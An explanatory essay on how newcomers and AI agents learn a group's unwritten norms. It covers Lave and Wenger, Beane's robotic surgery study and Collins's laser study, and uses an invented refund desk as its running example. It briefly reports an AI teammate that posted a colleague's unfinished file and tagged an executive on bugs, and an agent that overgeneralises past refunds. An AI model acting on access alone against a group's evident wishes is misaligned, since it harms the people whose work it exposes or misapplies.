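# Learning local practice by observation: apprenticeship, shadowing and historical work records

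## Local practice and the ways to learn it

Local practice is the way a particular group does its work, including its unwritten conventions. People have mostly learned it on the job from someone who already knew it, through apprenticeship, shadowing or just their first month of work. Companies now want AI systems to learn it too, and they largely rely on records of past work, such as old support requests, chat histories, code reviews and screen recordings. When OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier, a platform for running AI systems inside companies, it argued that "AI coworkers" need what new employees get, including onboarding, institutional knowledge and feedback. OpenAI was promoting its own product, but researchers draw the same comparison.

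### An invented refund desk

Suppose six people answer refund requests for an online shop that sells household goods. Their written policy fits on one page. Staff must check who the customer is, by email address or by name and postal code. They may refund each order only once, and only within thirty days after delivery. The money goes back to the original payment method or onto a gift card. Before doing anything, staff must read the details back to the customer and wait for a yes.

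The desk is made up, but its page of rules is realistic enough. Apart from the thirty days, the rules follow two policies that researchers wrote to test AI customer service, one in *$\tau$-bench* (2024) and one in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026).

The six also have a dozen habits that appear nowhere on the page:

- Customers keep anything that cost less than $15, because the return postage would eat up the refund.
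- Parcels that never arrived get a refund too, once somebody has looked at the courier's delivery photo.
- If a neighbour signed for the parcel, the customer gets a day to go and ask.
- Staff want a photograph of any breakage, except from customers of long standing.
- Anything above $200 goes past Marta, who has been there longest, before a colleague approves it.
- Refunds for wedding presents go onto a gift card, so that the giver never sees the money come back.
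- Nobody issues refunds after four on a Friday, when the payment system tends to pay twice.
- Anyone who has written three times about the same order gets a telephone call.
- For Christmas presents, the thirty days stretch to the end of January.
- When the same product comes back broken twice in a week, somebody tells the warehouse.
- A first reply never offers a discount in place of a refund.
- Staff enter "goodwill" as the reason for every exception, whatever the actual reason was.

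In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Brown and Duguid (1991) drew on field studies of people at work and concluded that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from how manuals, training programs and job descriptions describe it. Organisations nevertheless tend to rely on the manuals when they try to understand or improve the work.

Each item of local practice is a norm, meaning a requirement, recommendation or settled habit that members of a group expect one another to follow. If a new colleague approves a $300 refund without asking Marta, somebody will speak to her about it, so asking Marta is a norm. If she answers her oldest requests first while the other five start with the newest, nobody minds, so starting with the newest is not a norm, even though all five do it. An observer who only counts what people do cannot tell these cases apart. Norms also differ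 in force, since the check with Marta is required while the telephone call is closer to advice. Some norms are bad, such as writing "goodwill" on everything, which saves a few seconds and ruins the statistics. The written rules are norms too, as long as the six still expect one another to follow them.

An outsider can have full access to a group's files and still miss its norms. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their chats, documents and bug trackers. They interviewed 17 people who worked with it. In one team, the system tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. In another, somebody asked a colleague how her poster was coming along, she answered that it was looking good, and the system posted a link to the unfinished file. It had permission to open the file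 because she had put it in the team's folder, but a human teammate would probably have guessed that she did not want anyone to look yet.

### Four ways of learning it

A newcomer to the refund desk can learn its norms by being told, by watching, by taking part, or by reading records of past work. Most people do all four on their first day. The four are worth distinguishing because they differ in what the learner sees and in whether anyone notices when she misunderstands a norm.

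Being told covers reading a policy page, attending a training session and asking a colleague a question. The newcomer gets a rule in words, usually without the cases that gave rise to it. A person such as Marta can correct her if she repeats the rule slightly wrong, but a page can't. Either way, the teller has to think to mention the rule, or the learner has to think to ask.

AI systems are poor at asking for information that is missing from the records. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI systems build customer-service agents for simulated businesses, working from each business's records. In some tasks the researchers removed roughly twenty requirements from the records, so that the builders could get them only from a simulated client. Talking to the client made up 0.3% of everything the builders did. Builds in which the AI system asked no questions scored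 0.16 on average, and those in which it asked four or more scored 0.50, on a scale where 1 means that the finished agent handled every test conversation correctly. Better builders may ask more questions, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. One builder searched three times for a memo that the records cited, then gave up and delivered the agent without it, although one question to the client would have produced the missing figure.

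Every question that Shi and colleagues observed had a visible prompt, either a conflict between two records or a reference to a missing document. The refund desk's habit with wedding presents would produce neither, so a learner who asks only when the records look wrong would never ask about it.

Watching means sitting beside Marta while she works. The newcomer sees the case, the order in which Marta opens things, where she hesitates and what she doesn't bother to check. The newcomer may also pick up some of Marta's tacit knowledge, which is knowledge she uses but hasn't stated or can't state. The newcomer doesn't see Marta's reasons unless Marta thinks aloud. A wrong guess about why Marta opened the delivery photo can last for months, because the newcomer hasn't yet done any work for Marta to correct.

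In *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, Morrison (1993) surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking and other kinds of information mainly by observation. The survey shows which method they chose, but not which would have served them better.

Once the newcomer handles small refunds herself, she sees the results of her own decisions: the customer's reply, the double payment on Monday morning, the message from Marta. She can expect most of her corrections at this stage, and they take up her colleagues' time. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, describes new engineers who guess at conventions, break unstated norms and take up senior engineers' time with corrections for weeks or months. It argues that AI systems go through the same cycle. But colleagues have to be willing to correct them. One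 person whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed said that people would take the time to explain things to a junior colleague but expected an AI system to bring value from the start. A system can therefore take part in the work and still receive few corrections.

The newcomer is reading traces when she opens last year's support requests. She can get through hundreds in a day, including the work of people who have since left and cases too rare to come up in a month of sitting with Marta. She sees only what the work left behind. Nobody corrects her as she reads, because the colleague who wrote the entry doesn't know she is reading it. If she misunderstands it, the mistake comes to light only if someone later checks the work she based on it.

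AI systems do much of their learning about a company this way. According to *Hivemind* (2026), AI assistants now query companies' wikis, code, project trackers and chat platforms and are good at combining what they find there, while the knowledge that people pass directly to one another remains largely unaddressed. (The paper proposes a product-like remedy for that gap, so it has some interest in the gap being large.)

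### What a work record contains

A work record is any trace that work leaves behind. The main kinds are easiest to tell apart by following one refund through them.

A customer writes that her $240 lamp arrived in pieces. Her message opens a ticket, which is the desk's file on one request. A ticket holds a number, the customer's name and order, its opening and closing times, a status, the messages in both directions, and a few fields that staff fill in. Her ticket ends with "refund $240, reason: goodwill". The case files in Shi and colleagues' retail tasks are similar. One begins with a case number, the channel (chat) and a quality-check status ("approved"), then gives the conversation turn by turn. The conversation starts with a customer who cannot tell from the delivery photo where the driver left some storage baskets.

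Since $240 is above the limit, the colleague on the case asks Marta in the team's chat. The chat log stores each message with its sender, time and any emoji reactions. Here it holds "lamp, 240, ok?" and a thumbs-up. Interpreting the thumbs-up correctly takes some knowledge of how the desk works. As one of Qadri and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, people at work use such reactions to show that they have seen something or that somebody has dealt with it, and the difference matters when money is involved.

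A screen recording is a series of images of the display, often with a list of clicks and keystrokes. It would show the colleague open the photograph of the broken lamp, scroll through the customer's earlier orders and switch to the chat window, all before typing the amount.

The other two kinds of record come from programmers, and the shop has a couple who maintain the refund form. A commit is a saved change to the code. It contains the lines before and after the change, the author, the time and a short message. One commit might raise from $10 to $15 the value below which customers keep the item, with the message "raise keep-it limit". A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared version of the code. It contains the commits, a description and a review thread, in which colleagues comment on particular lines and then approve the change or ask for revisions. A reviewer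 might write, "Please move this to the settings file, we don't put amounts in the form." The reviewer is stating a norm that may not be written down anywhere else.

Businesses accumulate a lot of this material. For their simulated retailer, Shi and colleagues broke the support policy into 119 separate facts and spread them over 314 items, including 124 support transcripts, 38 email archives, 120 website screenshots and nine recorded working sessions. AI models generated the items, and the researchers made sure that every fact was either in at least one item or known to the client, which is not guaranteed in a real company.

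### What happens when an agent reads a record

An agent is an AI system that uses a language model and software tools to carry out tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". At the refund desk, software would give the model the policy page, a list of available tools and the customer's message. The model would then request an order lookup. The software would run the lookup and add the result to the text, and the model would continue from the longer text, perhaps by requesting the delivery photo. The loop would repeat until the model wrote a reply or issued a refund.

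A model's input, or context, is the text it works from at a given step. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to a working memory, and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model trained on. The window is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall information from their input less accurately as the input grows. Part of its explanation is that a model relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so an input ten times as long has a hundred times as many relationships.

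A person or program therefore has to choose which records go in. The AI builders in Shi and colleagues' tests mostly chose by keyword search. On the largest collection, a bank's roughly 1,700 files, each builder opened fewer than 80, and the resulting agents scored 1.1%. Across all tasks, the best of six configurations, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents built by an expert with access to the true rules.

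By contrast, training on records adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to bring its output closer to the examples. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* uses "parametric memory" to mean what a model can then produce without looking anything up.

In retrieval, software searches for records and places them in the model's input. If it places the ticket about the lamp there, the model can use the amount, the date and the word "goodwill" for the task at hand. The model can't use the ticket in the next task unless the software finds it and puts it in again. The same is true of notes that an agent saves in one session and loads in another, since they affect the model only when they come back as input. In fine-tuning, engineers train an existing model further. If they train it on ten thousand tickets, the general pattern of those tickets influences every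 later answer, even with no ticket in the input. Nobody can easily trace a particular habit to the tickets that produced it, and if Marta changed the $200 rule, clearing out the archive would not change the trained model.

### Two open questions

Observation may teach a newcomer things that written instructions do not. If the six wrote down their dozen habits, a newcomer who read the list might be able to do the job as they do it, or she might still learn more from a week beside Marta. If she would learn more, it matters for agents how much of it a ticket, a chat log or a recording of Marta's screen captures.

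Records can also mislead about current norms. The system that Qadri and colleagues studied treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and it cited out-of-date notes in live discussions as though they still applied. Those notes may have been right when they were written. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that keep memories of past work, includes the risk that an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to parcels that the customer had signed for. The original refunds were proper, but the agent draws the wrong rule from them. An agent that reads the refund desk's tickets from last January will find many refunds on purchases more than thirty days old, each with the reason "goodwill", and it will have to work out whether the desk would do the same today.

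## Tailors, meat cutters and surgeons: learning by taking part

*Situated Learning* (1991) makes the best-known argument for spending a week beside Marta, even though reading a list of her habits would be quicker. Its authors were Jean Lave, a social anthropologist, and Etienne Wenger, a former teacher with a doctorate in artificial intelligence. They drew on studies of midwives, tailors, naval quartermasters, supermarket meat cutters and members of Alcoholics Anonymous, and argued that people become competent by taking a growing part in what a group does.

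### What Lave and Wenger meant

They called this legitimate peripheral participation, which means learning as an accepted newcomer (legitimate) by doing small (peripheral) but real parts of a group's work (participation).

Participation means that the learner takes part in the actual work. Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"*, a web page that reproduces long passages from the book, contrasts this with school, where a pupil learning physics doesn't do what a physicist does. Peripheral means that she does only part of the work. At the refund desk, she might issue the $12 refunds and watch someone else issue the $300 ones. Legitimate means that the others accept her as belonging there. Someone who stole the desk's passwords could read everything Marta ever wrote, but nobody would answer his questions or give him a refund to try.

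Lave and Wenger's term for the group that the newcomer joins is a "community of practice". Wenger later defined this as a group of people who share a concern or a passion for something they do and get better at it by interacting regularly. According to *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, he expected members to build up a shared stock of experiences, stories, tools and ways of handling recurring problems. The six people at the refund desk are such a community, and their dozen habits are part of their shared stock. The people across the country who use the same payment software are not a community of practice, since most of them never deal with each other.

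In a passage included in Matuschak's notes on *Situated Learning*, Lave and Wenger describe learning as becoming a full participant, and say that being able to do new tasks is only part of that. This is the book's main claim. They thought the usual view, that knowledge starts outside a person and ends up inside, left out most of what happens. After six months at the desk, the newcomer knows the $200 rule, but her colleagues also send her their odd cases, and she would speak up if somebody skipped the check with Marta. Lave and Wenger would count all of these changes as her learning, with the rule as only one part.

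Lave and Wenger also insist, in extracts reprinted in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, that legitimate peripheral participation is a way of analysing learning, not a teaching technique. A company therefore can't adopt it just by calling new staff peripheral participants. This distinction makes the theory hard to refute, because whenever apprentices learn little, a defender can reply that they never really participated. It is easier to check the theory's parts separately, by asking whether the learners had access to skilled work, whether they got real tasks that became harder, whether the others accepted them, and whether anyone corrected them.

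### Tailors who learned trousers backwards

Lave studied how Vai and Gola tailors in Liberia learned their trade. Between 1973 and 1978, the tailors worked in a row of shops, mostly making cheap ready-to-wear trousers. An apprenticeship took five years on average. Each shop had several masters, so an apprentice could repeatedly see garments made from start to finish by people at every level of skill.

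Apprentices started with hats and children's drawers and worked their way up to formal clothes, ending with the Higher Heights suit. Once they could sew by hand, work the treadle machine and press clothes, they learned the stages of making each garment in reverse. To make trousers, a tailor cuts the cloth, sews the pieces together, and then hems the cuffs and attaches the buttons, but apprentices learned buttons and hems first, then sewing, and cutting last.

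The reverse order lets apprentices learn some things without explanation. An apprentice who hems cuffs can see how a nearly finished pair of trousers goes together. When he moves on to sewing, he learns which edges meet and which way round, so he understands why the pieces are shaped as they are before he cuts any himself. His early mistakes are also easier to fix, since he can sew a button on again but can't undo a wrong cut. Lave argued that this order minimized failures, especially serious ones. She based this on what she saw, and the account includes no comparison group that learned to cut first.

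Apprentices began learning each operation with a period of watching and rough attempts, which Lave called the "way in". They then practiced by repeating a stretch of production from beginning to end, even if they were better at some parts than others.

A refund desk could train people the same way. The newcomer would first write the closing message and enter the reason for refunds that Marta had already approved. Later she would work out the amount and the payment method. Last, after handling a few hundred of Marta's decisions, she would start deciding whether to refund at all. Someone who reads a few hundred closed tickets sees the same decisions but does no work on them that could go wrong.

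Learning this way takes little teaching. The book draws on Jordan's research to describe how Yucatec midwives learn. A girl whose mother or grandmother is a midwife runs errands, hears about difficult births and may eventually give massages to pregnant women. She rarely asks questions. Her mentor thinks of the arrangement mainly as help, because a girl who can do the massage saves her a trip.

### The apprentice at the wrapping machine

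Some apprentices do useful work that keeps them from learning. Lave and Wenger took their example of this from Marshall's 1972 study of supermarket meat cutters. The apprentices spent part of their time at a trade school, where they learned to sharpen knives, although by then a company delivered sharp ones to the stores. They also learned wholesale cuts that the stores didn't use.

The stores were not much better places to learn. A meat department made money by keeping its journeymen, the qualified cutters, on short repetitive tasks and putting apprentices wherever they were most productive, usually at the automatic wrapping machine. An apprentice who wrapped well stayed there until a new apprentice replaced him, which could take years.

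In some stores the machine stood where its operator could not see anyone cutting meat. A district manager told one apprentice to return some badly arranged trays to the journeymen. The apprentice said he was scared to go into the back room because everyone there knew so much about cutting meat and he knew nothing. He had a real, paid job at the edge of skilled work, but he could not see the cutting and had no next task to move on to.

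Apprentices in poor neighbourhoods got more practice cutting meat than those in wealthy ones, because the meat they spoiled cost the store less. In the busiest stores, even journeymen seldom learned the whole trade.

### Work that other people can check

Mistakes have to be visible before anyone can correct them. Hutchins, whose research Lave and Wenger also used, studied the quartermasters who plot the position of a US Navy helicopter transport. When the ship enters a harbour, six of them share the job. Some measure the depth or sight landmarks, and others combine the readings on a chart. Novices begin with the depth and the sightings and move one position at a time toward the chart. The readings travel in the same direction, so the people who receive them have usually done the jobs that produced them. The whole team can check the easiest jobs, which beginners do.

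Quartermasters learn their work in the order the team does it, while the tailors learned theirs in reverse, so the reverse order isn't essential. In both trades, beginners do small tasks that are part of the real work, near somebody who knows how to do them. Hutchins added that some tools let other people see more of the work than others do. At the refund desk, all six team members can see a question in the team chat, but nobody else can see an amount typed into a form until the money has been sent.

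A group can correct a newcomer without telling her she is wrong. New members of Alcoholics Anonymous learn to tell their life stories in the form that the group uses, though no one tells them how. When part of a newcomer's story doesn't fit, the others usually pass over it without objecting, take up the parts that do fit and add similar stories of their own. The newcomer can notice which of her remarks nobody took up. Someone reading a complete transcript of the meeting would have to know to look for this correction, because it lies in what people left unsaid.

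### Surgeons who could watch but seldom operate

Meat cutters at the wrapping machine could neither watch nor practise, so their case cannot show which of these losses hindered their learning. A later study of surgical trainees comes closer to separating the two, because the trainees could watch as much as they liked. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, published it in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2019. He compared open surgery with operations using the da Vinci system, a four-armed robot that a surgeon controls from a console about 15 feet from the patient.

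Beane spent about two years at five hospitals. He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more, along with residents (surgeons in training) whom those surgeons considered high-performing or average. He reports observing 94 operations and 478 hours in the article reprinted in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, Beane (2018) reports hundreds of procedures, so he may have counted differently.

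Open surgery mostly requires four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the resident. In robotic surgery, one expert can do nearly everything. Residents either stood at the bedside clearing smoke and fluid or sat at a second console and watched. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who leads much of an open prostate operation. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic prostate operation, she will be lucky to operate for more than fifteen minutes. UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) quotes Beane's estimate that residents get ten to twenty times less practice on the robot.

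Surgeons did correct the residents, often and in front of everyone. But a surgeon who disliked what he saw could tap a touch screen and take back control of the robot, leaving the resident with nothing to do but think about the mistake. One resident compared it to sitting in the corner in a dunce cap, and said that in open surgery you would still be working.

Most residents never learned to operate well with the robot, though all finished their training with the legal right to use it. "Watching a movie doesn't make you an actor," a senior surgeon told Beane. This supports Lave and Wenger's theory on this point, because the residents were allowed in the room and could watch an expert, but they did little of the work. The cause was similar to the one in the supermarkets, where the people in charge also got more done without a learner taking part.

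The few residents who succeeded fit the theory less well. Some specialised in robotics at medical school and neglected the rest of surgery. Others spent their spare time on simulators and videos, and many found ways to operate with little supervision, sometimes against hospital policy. Beane called all this shadow learning, and notes in his doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, that existing research on learning would not have predicted it. Several of these residents became skilled by avoiding the route their profession approved of, whereas Lave and Wenger would expect a newcomer's skill and acceptance by the group to grow together.

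The videos are records of work, and one resident told Beane that he had watched a one-hour recording perhaps 200 times. According to SurgRob's reprint, such recordings were of limited help, partly because surgeons had often published them as especially good examples. Nothing went wrong in them, so a trainee could not learn from them how to recover from a nicked blood vessel. Simulators had a similar gap, but a resident who became fluent with the controls by practicing on them might impress a senior surgeon and get more time on the real robot. The study doesn't show that anybody learned robotic surgery from recordings alone.

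Beane's study also can't show how much each tactic contributed, because he didn't assign residents to tactics and relied on senior surgeons to say who was doing well. Surgery requires manual skill that takes repeated supervised practice, whereas an office worker can learn to ask Marta about a $300 refund without it.

But Beane does report an office case, from Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank. Junior analysts there pulled company data out of software and passed it to senior partners, who did the valuations without them. In one group, the juniors and senior partners worked through the valuations together. They were slower and made mistakes that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned how a valuation worked, and the group discovered that software packages the bank had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

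Experienced surgeons also had to learn, and the movement from edge to centre describes their learning poorly. At the console they could not see the patient's body or the robot for most of the operation, so they relied on others to tell them if one of the robot's arms was pressing against the patient's head. Some surgeons new to robotics asked visiting residents for advice. In *Learning and Everyday Life*, Lave objects to treating learning only as the way a stable social order reproduces itself, because learning also changes that order. Newcomers in these hospitals sometimes knew more about the new practice than the people who were supposed to teach them.

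Green, Abrahamson and colleagues (2018) argue in *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* that hospitals need to rethink surgical apprenticeship for robotic surgery. One attempt is to train medical students as bedside assistants. UCSF (2025) reports that more than a dozen of its students have qualified, and that they get weekly emails with questions about how they are doing and feedback from the surgical teams. The role fits Lave and Wenger's account of learning by taking part. But many of the residents Beane studied got stuck at the bedside, so the role's value as training depends a lot on whether the students later get to operate.

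### The dispute over situated learning

In May 1996, the cognitive scientists John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon published a critique of situated learning in the journal *Educational Researcher*. Viadero (1996), in *Debate Over How Children Learn is Reignited*, reported on the argument that followed. A longer paper by Anderson, Reder and Simon, *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education*, sets out their evidence. They agreed that people's actions depend on the situation, but denied that knowledge stays tied to the place where someone learned it, that abstract teaching is of little use, and that instruction must take place in a highly social setting.

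As evidence that skills can transfer between tasks, they cited an experiment in which people learned several text editors in turn. Each new editor took less time to learn, and the number of procedures that two editors shared predicted how much time people saved. Transfer sometimes fails, but the fix may be simple. In another experiment, participants read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups along many roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. About 30% solved the problem, compared with 10% of people who had not read the story. Many more solved it after a hint that the story might help.

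On abstract teaching, they described an experiment in which children threw darts at a target 12 inches under water. One group also heard an explanation of how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at that depth, but when the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better. The example that most challenges the case for long apprenticeships is telling male day-old chicks from female ones, which people spend years learning from experts. Twenty minutes of instruction brought novices up to the experts' level.

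Somebody had to put that instruction together before anyone could teach it. Somebody also has to collect the refund desk's habits, though these are far easier to state, most of them in one sentence. If Anderson and colleagues are right, a newcomer with the full list could do much of the job on her first day, and the hard part is getting the list.

They thought some jobs were easier to learn in pieces. An accountant has to know both tax law and how to deal with clients, but will learn the law faster without a client in the room. In their view, how specific the training should be depends on what it costs and how much the work varies. Someone who will do the same few tasks for years may be better off learning just those.

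They also pointed out that apprentices pick up bad norms. Experienced Los Angeles police officers often told recruits to forget everything they had learned at the academy, and Anderson and colleagues blamed this kind of apprenticeship for searches without warrants. The educationist Mark Tennant, quoted in *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice*, thought Lave and Wenger were so keen to discredit formal education that they neglected questions of power and public accountability. Their theory explains how a recruit becomes a full member of a squad, but it offers no grounds for trusting the squad's practices.

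James Greeno replied in 1997 that the critics had attacked claims his side did not make. According to the Mathematical Association of America's summary, *A Critique of Situated Cognition*, he did not hold that group learning always works or that practising alone is useless. His own explanation of the darts result was that the lesson about light had made the children notice how the water shifted the target's apparent position. He also distinguished abstract knowledge from general knowledge. Pupils who can rearrange symbols correctly without knowing what they represent have learned something abstract, but they can't do much with it. A refund clerk who has learned "above $200, ask Marta" may also be stuck when Marta is on holiday, if the clerk doesn't know what she checks.

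Greeno had a point about the caricature. But Lave and Wenger wrote that mastering knowledge and skill requires newcomers to move toward full participation, and the chick experiment makes that hard to accept as a rule for every skill. Matuschak concluded that the two sides were talking past each other. In his view, Greeno never really answered the critics, and the critics underrated meaning and identity.

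In a joint statement, Anderson, Greeno and colleagues' *Perspectives on Learning, Thinking, and Activity* (2000), the four opponents later agreed that abstract teaching sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. They noted that orchestral musicians practise both alone and together. For any given job, someone still has to find out which parts a newcomer can learn alone.

### What an agent gets from reading

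An agent that only reads old records has wide access, but it is roughly in the position of the meat wrapper, who saw the meat only after someone else had cut it. A closed ticket shows the finished work, but not Marta's hesitation over the delivery photo.

Reading tickets also gives the agent no responsibility. A company could add responsibility in steps, first having the agent draft replies for a person to send, then letting it issue the $12 refunds, then larger ones. If the company skips those steps and gives the agent the whole queue after it has only read tickets, the agent's first refund could be for $300.

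An agent can learn from the corrections reviewers gave other people. But it cannot find out this way that it has misunderstood a ticket, just as the resident could not have learned from his video that he was holding an instrument badly.

The group has not accepted the agent at all, and permission to open files does not replace acceptance, as the case of the unfinished poster showed. An agent may well learn how the group talks before it learns the group's norms. Lave and Wenger thought that newcomers had to learn to talk like members to take part, and chat logs are full of such talk. Colleagues who read a fluent message in the desk's style might overestimate how much the agent knows about the desk.

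These gaps matter more for some habits than for others. Hundreds of tickets show customers keeping items that cost less than $15, so an agent could learn that habit from access to the tickets alone. A refund for a wedding present is recorded as a gift card, perhaps without the reason. The rule against refunds after four on a Friday leaves only a gap in the timestamps, which could equally mean that staff go home early. An apprentice would learn the rule the first time she tried to issue a refund then and somebody stopped her.

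## The laser that written instructions could not reproduce

Few people would expect to learn a manual trade such as tailoring or surgery from a book. Physics is a harder test of the value of working beside someone, because physicists publish accounts of what they did for readers with the same training. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found nobody who had built one from written sources alone.

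### Copying the TEA laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser works by passing short pulses of electricity through carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to cross a gas as a spark, but the laser needs it to spread out evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by making the pulses too short for a spark to form and sending them across the laser instead of along it. Origin first ran the device in 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

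In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, mostly by asking each one for the names of others. He interviewed people there, and later at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had learned what it needed because, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), a working TEA laser could make the wall smoke.

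Several groups tried to build the laser from articles, preprints and internal reports, and all of them failed. People mostly learned from publications what others had achieved. The laboratories that succeeded, apart from Origin, had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Collins traced twelve main transfers of information, four of which involved somebody moving for an extended period.

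Builders often failed after one visit and then telephoned or went back. Whom they asked also mattered. Two of Collins's interviewees described attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself, and both attempts failed.

### A wire that was too long

One detail that builders missed was the length of a wire. The laser has a large, heavy capacitor that stores the charge for each pulse. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. But a long lead has a high inductance, so it opposes rapid changes in current, and the laser wouldn't work. The diagram showed that the two parts were connected, but not that the distance between them mattered. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built a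 frame too.

In another case the instructions made the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to follow them very precisely. A group that tried could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes. Collins thought the group could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

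The people giving advice did not fully understand the laser either. One developer said he had four conflicting theories of how his devices worked. A British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

But scientists left out some of the missing information on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In 2021 Collins remembered the journals as having very good information about building the laser, but in 1974 he had reported that some builders found the early articles more misleading than helpful. If the earlier account is right, the failures happened partly because scientists withheld information, so they are weaker evidence about what a frank author could have conveyed.

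### Pork fat and patience

Secrecy is a weaker explanation in Collins's later study, because some of the crucial advice was already in print. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows an attempt to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how slowly a material's vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

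To measure Q, experimenters hang a small crystal in a loop of thread, set it ringing in a vacuum and record how the vibration fades. Any friction at the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes the Q look lower than it is. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov returned in 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

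The group now switched from steel piano wire to fine Chinese silk and learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread. The Moscow team's book had a diagram with a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. The book also recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. It couldn't give the right amount, because experimenters judged that by looking at the band of grease on the crystal. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow group tried this, they found that some people's grease worked better than others' and began noting in the laboratory records whose they had used.

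The group's leader said they had learned patience most of all. They used to accept a result if it stayed the same for a morning, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, making one tiny change after another. Collins proposed that scientists should report how many attempts a measurement had taken them and how many it still took. That would give readers some idea of the patience required, although it wouldn't tell them what to adjust.

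### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. In a passage quoted in *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012), he pointed out that we can recognise a face among a million but usually can't tell how we do it. Collins had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that tacit knowledge was what his laser paper was about. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided it into three kinds:

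- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that the other person needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do without the person being able to explain how, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it by sharing in the community's life. Knowing how to use a language is an example.

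In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational tacit knowledge. They could not have known that at the time, because all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel the same to a learner, and each seems to require time with someone who has it.

A manual can hold relational knowledge well if the writer knows what the reader needs to be told. "Keep the capacitor lead short" takes only one line. A video of a working laboratory would show the metal frame, but the viewer would have to guess why it was there. A log file, a list of events that a machine or program records as they happen, is even less useful. It might contain the voltage and timing of every pulse but omit the length of the lead, because nobody had thought to measure it.

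A manual conveys somatic knowledge poorly, because the reader still has to practise any movement it describes. A video shows the movement better, but not how hard the hands are pressing. A log of forces and positions would be of little use to a human learner, but it might be enough for a machine, which can follow numbers without a feel for the work. Collins thinks science can in principle explain this kind of knowledge. Refund work requires very little of it.

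Collective knowledge is harder to put into words, and Collins doubts that anyone can do it by any method now in sight. His example from 1974 is the letter x in algebra. A pupil knows that x means the same in chalk as in ink, that a capital X may mean something different, and that x can have another value in the next equation. Anyone who tried to write down all these rules would end up listing every past use of x, and the list still wouldn't settle what x means the next time. The phrase "customers of long standing", who needn't send the refund desk a photograph of a breakage, raises the same problem. The manual could define it as five years, but the six would soon have to decide whether it covers someone with four years and fifty orders.

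Videos and logs contain examples of such judgements, and a very large number of examples may convey more than Collins expected. In 2001 he wrote that people can pass on abilities like speaking a native language only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models now produce acceptable sentences after training on text, without anyone giving them the rules. This suggests that records can carry at least some collective knowledge. But the models had far more text than any refund desk will produce, and they learn from it how people wrote at the time.

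### The baker and the bread machine

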